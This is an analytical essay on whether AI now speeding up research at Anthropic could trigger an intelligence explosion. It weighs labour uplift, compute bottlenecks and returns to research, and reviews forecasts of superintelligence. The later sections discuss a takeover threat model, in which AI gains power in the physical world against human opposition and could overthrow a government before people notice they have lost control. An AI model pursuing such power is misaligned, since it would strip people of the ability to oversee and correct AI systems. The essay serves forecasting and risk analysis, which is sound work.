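METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company could leave its training runs on trend and put extra chips into experiments. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and 2.8 times the trend would be a very large increase. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If experiment compute was already growing at that rate, Anthropic would have needed more than eight times as much of it within a year, and would have had to take much of it from customers or training runs. A smaller increase seems quite likely, and even twice the trend would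 reduce the required uplift from 7.8 to 3.9.

AI could also be credited with the extra chips, since Anthropic would have had little use for them without the extra ideas. That is a reasonable way to explain the past, but it is less helpful for forecasting the next few months, because a company can move chips to experiments only until it has none left to spare from other uses.

### Eight times as much code

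Labour uplift can be estimated from Anthropic's records of its own code rather than from the capabilities index. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code per engineer began in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and steepened in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

In July, Kwa estimated what this might mean for research as a whole. His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Their uplift is then the square root of the increase in code, which is √8, or about 2.8. As in Cotra's reasoning about compute, more code is less useful when the rest of the work has not kept up.

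He then varied how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. If they can hardly do so, they would move most of their time to other tasks, and AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for code to grow eightfold. If they can substitute easily, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and AI would only need to have made coding about four times as fast. The two cases give similar uplifts, 2.75 and 3.1. Kwa also considered that AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

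All these figures are based on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa found that correcting for this would lower the uplift to about two. People also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand; someone at METR might redo a project's entire statistical analysis to check one result. However, if AI made the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 estimate would rise to 3.2.

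Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for AI's help with code, far below Cotra's 10. But his figure leaves out help with other work and uses data that end in June. AI has improved since then, and METR's assessment ran until late October.

The code figures also help date AI's contribution to the speedup. Code per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the next quarter. Kwa's simplest method converts the 2.5 into an uplift of about 1.6. Cotra's formula, applied in reverse with s at 0.5, implies that this uplift would have made total progress only about 13% faster. This supports METR's view that something other than AI caused much of the speedup in late 2025. The case for AI as the main cause is stronger for 2026, when code output grew fastest.

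### Can staff judge their own speed?

Anthropic's employees have reported larger gains than Kwa calculated. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold, and by October the average in the company's informal polls was about twelvefold. Cotra notes that twelvefold is surprisingly close to her figure of 10. But her method gives anything from about 3 to more than 10, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet settle, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

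METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In its early 2025 trial, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower when they used it. One of METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026 was also that calibrated answers are hard to get.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers were using models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes some of their misjudgment to inexperience with AI. In METR's later work, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of about 2x. METR could no longer run a randomised trial, which would have been the best way to check this, because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI had become useful.

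In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the October figure from 12 to 8, which is still very large. But there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size. A programmer who spends ten minutes on a task that used to take two hours may remember that task when voting in a poll, and forget the afternoon spent waiting for an experiment or deciding what to try next. According to Kwa, Anthropic wrote in April that its speedup was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

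Cotra's formula, run in reverse, gives the speedup in total progress that each estimate would produce if experiment compute stayed on trend:

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Total speedup if s = 0.5 | Total speedup if s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

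These speedups leave out Cotra's correction for harder ideas, so they are somewhat too high. By this method, Kwa's estimate implies that AI accounts for between a third and a half of the 1.9-fold speedup METR measured. The October polls imply a larger speedup than METR measured over the whole year, but not larger than METR thought possible. For AI to account for 80% of the speedup, researchers would need about a fourfold to sixfold uplift, more than the code figures support but well below what Anthropic's staff now report.

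## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Even if AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times faster, that could be a one-off gain. Christiano's argument depends on the gain growing, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner even after the easiest ones have been made. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has instead taken ever more research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI could be an exception because AI itself can do the research.

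### A model with two numbers

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or a similar number of better ones. Two numbers determine how the growth rate of S changes.

The first number, λ (lambda), is the return to extra research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The second, β (beta), is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, each time S doubles, the same researchers make progress at 57% of their former speed.

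Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort then rises in step with S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to

S^(λ − β)

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, doubling S gives twice as many researchers, each 57% as productive as before. Progress becomes 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. Growth speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller.

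The size of the difference matters a great deal. In these examples the first doubling always takes three months:

| λ − β | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 months | 0.13 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months | Never |
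| −0.2 | 5.2 months | 10.4 months | 61 months | Never |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When λ − β is positive, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If λ − β is 0.2, the first doubling takes 3 months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.87), or about 23 months. Even in the bottom row, where progress keeps slowing down, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about five years.

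Nothing real reaches infinity, so the model must fail at some point. At a difference of 0.5, the tenth doubling takes about four days and the twentieth about three hours, but training a new AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Software also has limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed, and every task presumably needs some minimum amount of calculation. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed 2025 model therefore includes the distance to these limits among its main assumptions. The simple model is useful only until the limits start to matter, and nobody knows how many doublings that will take.

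A rough calculation can test Christiano's figure of six months. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, matching the progress since 2017 would take 14 or 15 doublings of efficiency. With λ − β at 0.5 and a first doubling of three months, they would take about ten months. To fit them into six, the first doubling would have to take less than two months, about a quarter of the time it takes at the historical rate. So even with strong feedback, Christiano's figure requires full automation to start with a large jump in speed.

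### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, usually written r. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, growth speeds up. During a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, with both on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, r is 1.

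Eth and Davidson applied this method in March 2025. They compared how quickly algorithms had improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown, put r between 1 and 4, and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects later estimates and some earlier ones. Davidson and Houlden got 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used both computer vision and language models. Tadepalli's own estimate uses the efficiency of running AI models.

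| Evidence | r | Range | λ − β if λ is 1 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 | 115% as long as the last |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 87% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 72% |

The published estimates therefore cover almost all the worked examples, from progress that slows down to a thousandfold gain in under a year. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to Christiano, and the only one in the table whose range lies entirely above 1.

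All of them depend on how fast algorithms have improved, which outsiders have had to infer. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, and two of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for training as a whole. If research inputs triple each year, these give an r of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Kaplan's December remark that algorithms have dominated recent progress is a reason to favour the higher figures. But research inputs may now be growing faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than it used to be.

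### When experiments become the bottleneck

So far the model has included researchers as the only input to research. But their ideas have to be tested on chips, and a company can't add many in a few months. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another.

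At an elasticity of 1, with labour and compute equally important, we get the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used, the square root of labour times the square root of compute. At an elasticity of one half, with the same equal weights, each input is hard to replace, and the formula becomes

research input = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

L is labour and C is experiment compute, and both start at 1. Holding compute at 1 gives the following results:

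| Labour | Research input, elasticity 1 | Research input, elasticity one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

The two columns are close at first, so a company whose researchers had become twice as fast would struggle to tell which one described its situation. When researchers are ten times as fast, the difference is large. At an elasticity of one half, even a billion AI researchers could not double the original pace.

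METR's 1.9-fold figure therefore bears on the bottleneck as well as on the speedup. If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, it implies algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 7.8 at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of one half, no uplift would be enough, because 2.8 is above the ceiling of 2. At least one of the assumptions would have to give way:

- **More experiment compute.** If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, the ceiling would rise to 4, and an uplift of 4.7 would be enough.
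- **A smaller speedup.** METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers requires algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, which an uplift of 9 would provide.
- **A larger role for algorithms in the past.** If algorithms supplied nine tenths of earlier progress and AI caused 80% of the speedup, the requirement is again 1.8.

None of these is far-fetched. But taken at face value, METR's main estimate is evidence that Anthropic has not so far faced a compute bottleneck as tight as an elasticity of one half would imply.

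Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, they can probably substitute one for the other easily.

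This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is hardly a bottleneck. But a researcher at the frontier may need experiments nearly as large as the latest model, and those models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

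We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

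Their theoretical result is more useful than either number. With chips fixed and AI able to replace human researchers completely, the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity:

- Above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the simple model.
- At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed β. With equal shares, r must be above 2.
- Below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

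The middle case shows that the evidence is finely balanced. The language-model estimate of 1.89 is just below the threshold of 2, but Greenblatt's slightly larger weight of 0.55 for labour lowers the threshold to about 1.82, which puts the same estimate above it. The historical estimates also come from years when compute and staff grew together, so they are weak evidence of what labour could achieve alone.

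Eth and Davidson think there are ways round the bottleneck. With better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps a lot if small experiments are good enough, but less if experiments have to keep up with frontier models, because the same algorithms make those models more capable too. AI would then need to get better at predicting from a small test how an idea will work in a large model. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a researcher who can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. They assume AI is no better at this than people are. If AI kept getting better at it, the bottleneck would ease, but the history of Muon and other optimizers suggests extrapolation is one of the harder parts of AI research.

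Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithmic advances pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only until there isn't enough compute to use them, and then progress stops. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods.

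### Faster progress without an explosion

The models above start from full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and eight other economists asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in human staff or compute. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

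1. The return to research, r, which they set at 1.
2. The proportional gain in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the quantity they know least about.
3. The number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5.

So the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

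They made a rough comparison by assuming that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no measurable help in February 2025 and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, so the gain is about 9% per point, too little for the loop to sustain itself. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and they consider it very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't raise research effort proportionally when research depends on experiments too. But they expect the gain per point to rise, and it could already have risen recently without showing clearly in an average over 16 points.

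The conclusion is also less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%. Their figure of 9% would then already make the loop strong enough.

Later reports from Anthropic's staff don't clearly show a stronger loop. Reported uplift roughly tripled, from fourfold in March 2026 to twelvefold in October. If each point raised uplift by 15%, tripling it would take about eight points. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the best models gained about ten points every seven months, and Anthropic has been moving faster than that. So even if the staff's reports are accurate, each point has probably raised uplift by less than 15%.

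A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. It adds 60% to whatever progress comes from hiring and new chips, that addition brings a further 36%, then 22%, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 times the original pace of algorithmic progress and stays there. If the company stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow.

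METR's doubling therefore doesn't prove that an explosion has begun, but this weaker loop would not quite produce it either. If algorithms start out improving threefold a year and λ and β are both 1, a loop of 0.6 would make algorithmic progress only about 1.7 times as fast after a year. METR's main estimate implies 2.8 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress. Either the loop has recently become stronger than 0.6, or AI became much more useful in a single jump that would not automatically repeat. Such a jump might happen when agents first become reliable enough to run experiments by themselves.

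Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one step ten times cheaper, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, and even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress looks explosive while AI improves the easier step, then stalls until AI can improve the other.

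They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get better at optimising algorithms at an accelerating rate without accelerating at everything else. They consider this the more likely outcome in the near term. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence in Christiano's sense, but it might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn efficiently from experience after release.

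In a July 2026 note for METR on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham considered reasons an acceleration might stop, including shortages of data, experiments and training compute. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. This is compatible with the paper's calculation, which they call very loose, because they doubt the loop was strong enough then to sustain an acceleration but don't know whether it will stay that weak.

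### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

The simple model treats researchers as interchangeable. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer science students would outperform Radford at AI research. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

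Tadepalli's model, published in October, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run trained models. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each.

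Tadepalli estimated efficiency by pooling four measurements of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Together they imply that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the lengths of the 96 tasks METR had timed skilled people doing. If research work is spread across task lengths as those 96 tasks are, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs a human. After removing the part of the trend that came from growing compute, Tadepalli got a ratio of 3.45, which is above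 1.

Both numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. The only obstacle was insufficient efficiency in 37% of runs and insufficient capability in 7%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

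The ratio for capability is probably the less reliable of the two, even though it is far above the threshold. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own research. If choosing research directions and designing tests stay hard for AI, the share of work that needs people will shrink more slowly than the time horizons suggest. The ratio is high enough to stay above the threshold despite a good deal of this slowing, but not if there are some tasks that AI can't do at any length.

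The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, as Tadepalli says. It tests whether AI labour can replace human labour fast enough for an explosion. This happened in 49% of runs, but a compute bottleneck could still prevent an explosion in those scenarios. Even with this omission, which favours an explosion, the historical data are inconclusive.

### Naam's case against an explosion

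The futurist Ramez Naam draws a firmer conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) cited the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but not to leap suddenly to superintelligence.

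That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, but more cautious assumptions produce it. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive (Kwa's central estimate for coding help) over the same 16 points, and labour is half of research, each point raises research effort by about 3%. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger, or two and a half times stronger if algorithms improve tenfold a year. Naam's range is therefore reasonable, but it depends on cautious answers to several open questions at once.

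In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that AI could still automate only short pieces of research and that there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. He also expects each gain in capability to bring a smaller speedup than the last, and says that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money.

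METR's report has made the last of these points out of date, at least for Anthropic. It surprised people who were much less sceptical than Naam. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam had written that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

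His point about resources is harder to answer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a similar argument in November. Smith reports that they found AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it had cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that conclusion, which in the simple model means only that β is positive. Rising costs prevent an explosion if they rise faster than AI adds to the supply of research, so spending figures from a period when people did most of the work can't settle whether an explosion will happen.

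In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argued that large groups of agents working in parallel are less effective than many people believe. This is an argument for a low λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents would make progress only ten times as fast. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes shows that about 10,000 agents can solve a problem no one else had solved, but it doesn't show that 1,000 agents would have failed or taken ten times as long.

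Smith quotes Patel's reply that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and could do so around the clock. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so speed avoids the problem that makes large teams inefficient. But thinking faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner, so it would help little if agents spend most of their time waiting for results.

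### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR could see better than any of these writers whether Anthropic was running into limits. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

This is some evidence against a tight bottleneck, which should have been visible by now. At an elasticity of one half, a company whose researchers were already ten times as fast would gain only 5% from doubling their speed again, and its staff would surely notice that better models barely helped any more. METR's finding is therefore inconsistent with the combination of a bottleneck that tight and the large uplift Anthropic's employees report. If the true uplift is closer to two or three times, METR could have missed the bottleneck, because progress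 at that level looks much the same with or without one.

METR also observed a company whose compute was still growing. A loop that depends on new chips can run smoothly as long as they keep arriving, but most of the models in this debate estimate what would happen if they stopped. If no bottlenecks appear over the next year, that would be a favorable sign for continued acceleration, but it would not show that the acceleration could sustain itself without new chips.

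Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't see how much experiment compute the company used, whether its researchers were waiting for chips, or which possible bottlenecks METR examined. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish much of what is missing, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. With those figures, outsiders could estimate the strength of the loop from current data instead of relying on chess programs, staff surveys and guesses about compute.

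## How could superintelligence follow within months?

A strong feedback loop in AI research would first produce AI that is extremely good at AI research. Superintelligence in Christiano's sense has to be better than humans at almost everything, and a takeover would also require power over people and machines outside the data centre. The phrase "within months" tends to blur three periods:

- **Automation** is the wait from today until AI can do all AI R&D.
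- **Breadth** is the wait from then until AI is better than experts at everything people do on computers.
- **Physical power** is the wait from then until AI can get its way in the physical world against human opposition.

Christiano's September range of "several months to several years" covers only automation, and he allows another six months for breadth. On the podcast, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which covers both periods. Patel introduced the episode with the same figure but applied it to superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government", which adds the time needed to gain physical power. Christiano seems to expect that time to be short, since he thinks humans would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. When he asks whether the world is three, six or 12 months from AI that could overthrow a government,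 he is including all three periods.

The one-in-three estimate is a stronger claim than it looks. Allowing six months for breadth, it requires full automation by about May 2027. The chance of automation by then must be at least one in three if an explosion is certain to follow, and about two in three if an explosion has only an even chance. A faster explosion would relax this requirement a little. But Christiano's own range for automation spans several years, so his estimate leaves little room for doubt that an explosion would follow.

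The periods may also overlap, because AI might be able to overthrow a government before it can outperform every expert. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the point at which AI is visibly in charge. People could pass the first point without noticing.

### Learning outside the data centre

On the podcast, Christiano discussed how developers would train AI during an intelligence explosion. The main difficulty is getting new data. Today's models learned from text that people wrote over decades and from tasks that a computer can mark. Six months would leave little time to gather new experience from courtrooms, building sites or hospitals, so automated researchers would have to train their successors mainly on material that computers can produce, such as code, mathematics, games and simulated offices. Christiano argued, in Patel's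 summary, that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people had little hope of matching.

The main objection is what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how well a system performs in simulation and in the world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a case where the gap was easy to cross. The company Figure gave a robot years' worth of walking practice in a few hours of simulation, and the real robot could then walk without any adjustment. The method works less well for many other tasks. For example, a simulated courtroom can teach an AI system only as much about judges as its designers knew how to include. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales, and he does not expect massive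 disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) describes researchers testing AI managers in a real café and shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concluded that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and that the nature of the gap between clean and messy work was one of the biggest open questions in AI forecasting. Better models have come out since, but nothing suggests that this gap has closed as quickly as the one in mathematics.

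Patel has long raised a related objection, that models lack certain learning abilities. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week usually does better by the second month. A model that makes the same mistake can keep notes, but its weights normally don't change until the developer trains it again.

Christiano argues that superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience. On this view, a system could be deployed without knowing how a law firm works, as long as it could learn the job faster than a person could.

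Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes a similar sequence in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, once AI has taken over the whole research process. Today's weaknesses would then disappear fairly quickly, including data inefficiency (needing far more examples than a person does to learn something). The resulting AI would learn quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience, so developers would not have to build a simulator for every profession to make it broadly capable.

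Researchers could develop a good deal of this ability inside a data centre. They could give a model a game it had never seen, count how many attempts it needed to play well, and change its training until that number fell. A computer can score this test, so AI might improve at it for the same reasons it improved at mathematics. But a player gets clear feedback when it loses a game. In most office work the feedback is late or ambiguous, and a method that learns quickly from clear feedback may do much worse there.

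Current methods are some way from what Christiano describes. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 describes another episode of Patel's podcast, in which three AI researchers discussed how models might keep learning after release. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Without a solution, a company could not simply send out thousands of copies of a model and combine what each learned.

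Christiano's answer to Patel therefore depends on a discovery that no one has made yet. Automated researchers might make it, and they would have a strong reason to look for it. O'Neill raised the opposite possibility, that AI needs new basic methods to get much smarter but today's AI may not be able to invent them. In that case progress would stall before it reached breadth. When asked what would most likely explain why no explosion had happened by 2036, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, chose the sim-to-real gap.

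Tom Davidson disagrees. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with his colleague James Tillman, he thinks neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an explosion. They also discuss how much more efficient AI could become than a human brain. One estimate uses Chinchilla scaling, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. It suggests that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate. Even if it is right, such a brain would need far more experience to make up for its small size, and a six-month explosion would lack real-world experience.

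Faster learning would also do little to shorten physical delays. A system might learn more from each medical trial than people do, but the patients would take just as long to recover. AI could gain physical power quickly if it could act through people and existing equipment, but it would take much longer if it needed new factories and robots first.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that superintelligence could arrive within a year. If her estimate of a ten-fold labour uplift is right, Anthropic's researchers now do a year's work in about a month. Better models should speed up this work further, which would produce even better models sooner. If this continues, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence by late 2027.

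The ten-fold uplift is an interpretation of what has already happened, but the argument depends mostly on the prediction that the gains will keep compounding. Cotra calls this a reasonable default expectation, but makes her conclusion conditional on it.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much depends on it. Suppose superintelligence is N years away at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and that progress now runs at twice that pace. If the pace doubles again every T years, the time needed is

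T × log₂(1 + 0.35 N/T)

The table gives the result in years for three values of N. Ten years is close to the amount of progress since the Transformer.

| What happens to the pace | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Doubles every year | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Doubles every six months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
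| Doubles every three months | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If superintelligence is ten years of progress away, it could arrive anywhere from November 2027 to November 2031, depending only on how the pace of progress changes from here. All five rows are consistent with the one doubling measured so far. If the next doubling takes roughly a year, like the last one, superintelligence arrives in early 2029. For it to arrive within a year, the pace would have to double about every three months.

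The distance to superintelligence is as uncertain as the pace of progress. Nobody knows what score on a capabilities index would amount to superintelligence, or whether progress on such an index leads there at all. But the distance matters less when progress accelerates faster. In the bottom row, quadrupling the distance adds only about six months, compared with seven and a half years at a constant pace. People who expect progress to compound therefore tend to worry less about exactly how far today's models have to go.

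Cotra's own assumptions about labour and experiments provide a test of whether such rapid doubling is plausible. Under those assumptions, if experiment compute stays on trend, the labour uplift must quadruple to double the speed of algorithmic progress. Four doublings in a year would therefore require the uplift to rise from 10 to more than 2,500, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March and 12 in October. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about 80.

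The recent trend alone is therefore much too slow. Full automation could produce the missing jump, because the number of researchers would then depend on chips rather than people. On these assumptions, Cotra's date holds only if automation comes well before the end of the year, and Christiano's six months require the same.

### When might AI take over AI research?

The 18-month prediction that Christiano cited refers to OpenAI's September post. The company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but this system would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, which is less than full automation. The date is also OpenAI's own target, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors. OpenAI did reach its previous target, the research intern, on schedule by its own measurements. If the automated researcher arrives on time and counts as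 full automation, Christiano's six-month timeline would put superintelligence in September 2028.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects automation sooner. Its new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November, five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All six forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

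They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all office work. The six give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They therefore expect AI to reach this breadth soon after automation. As recently as August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

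The group used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
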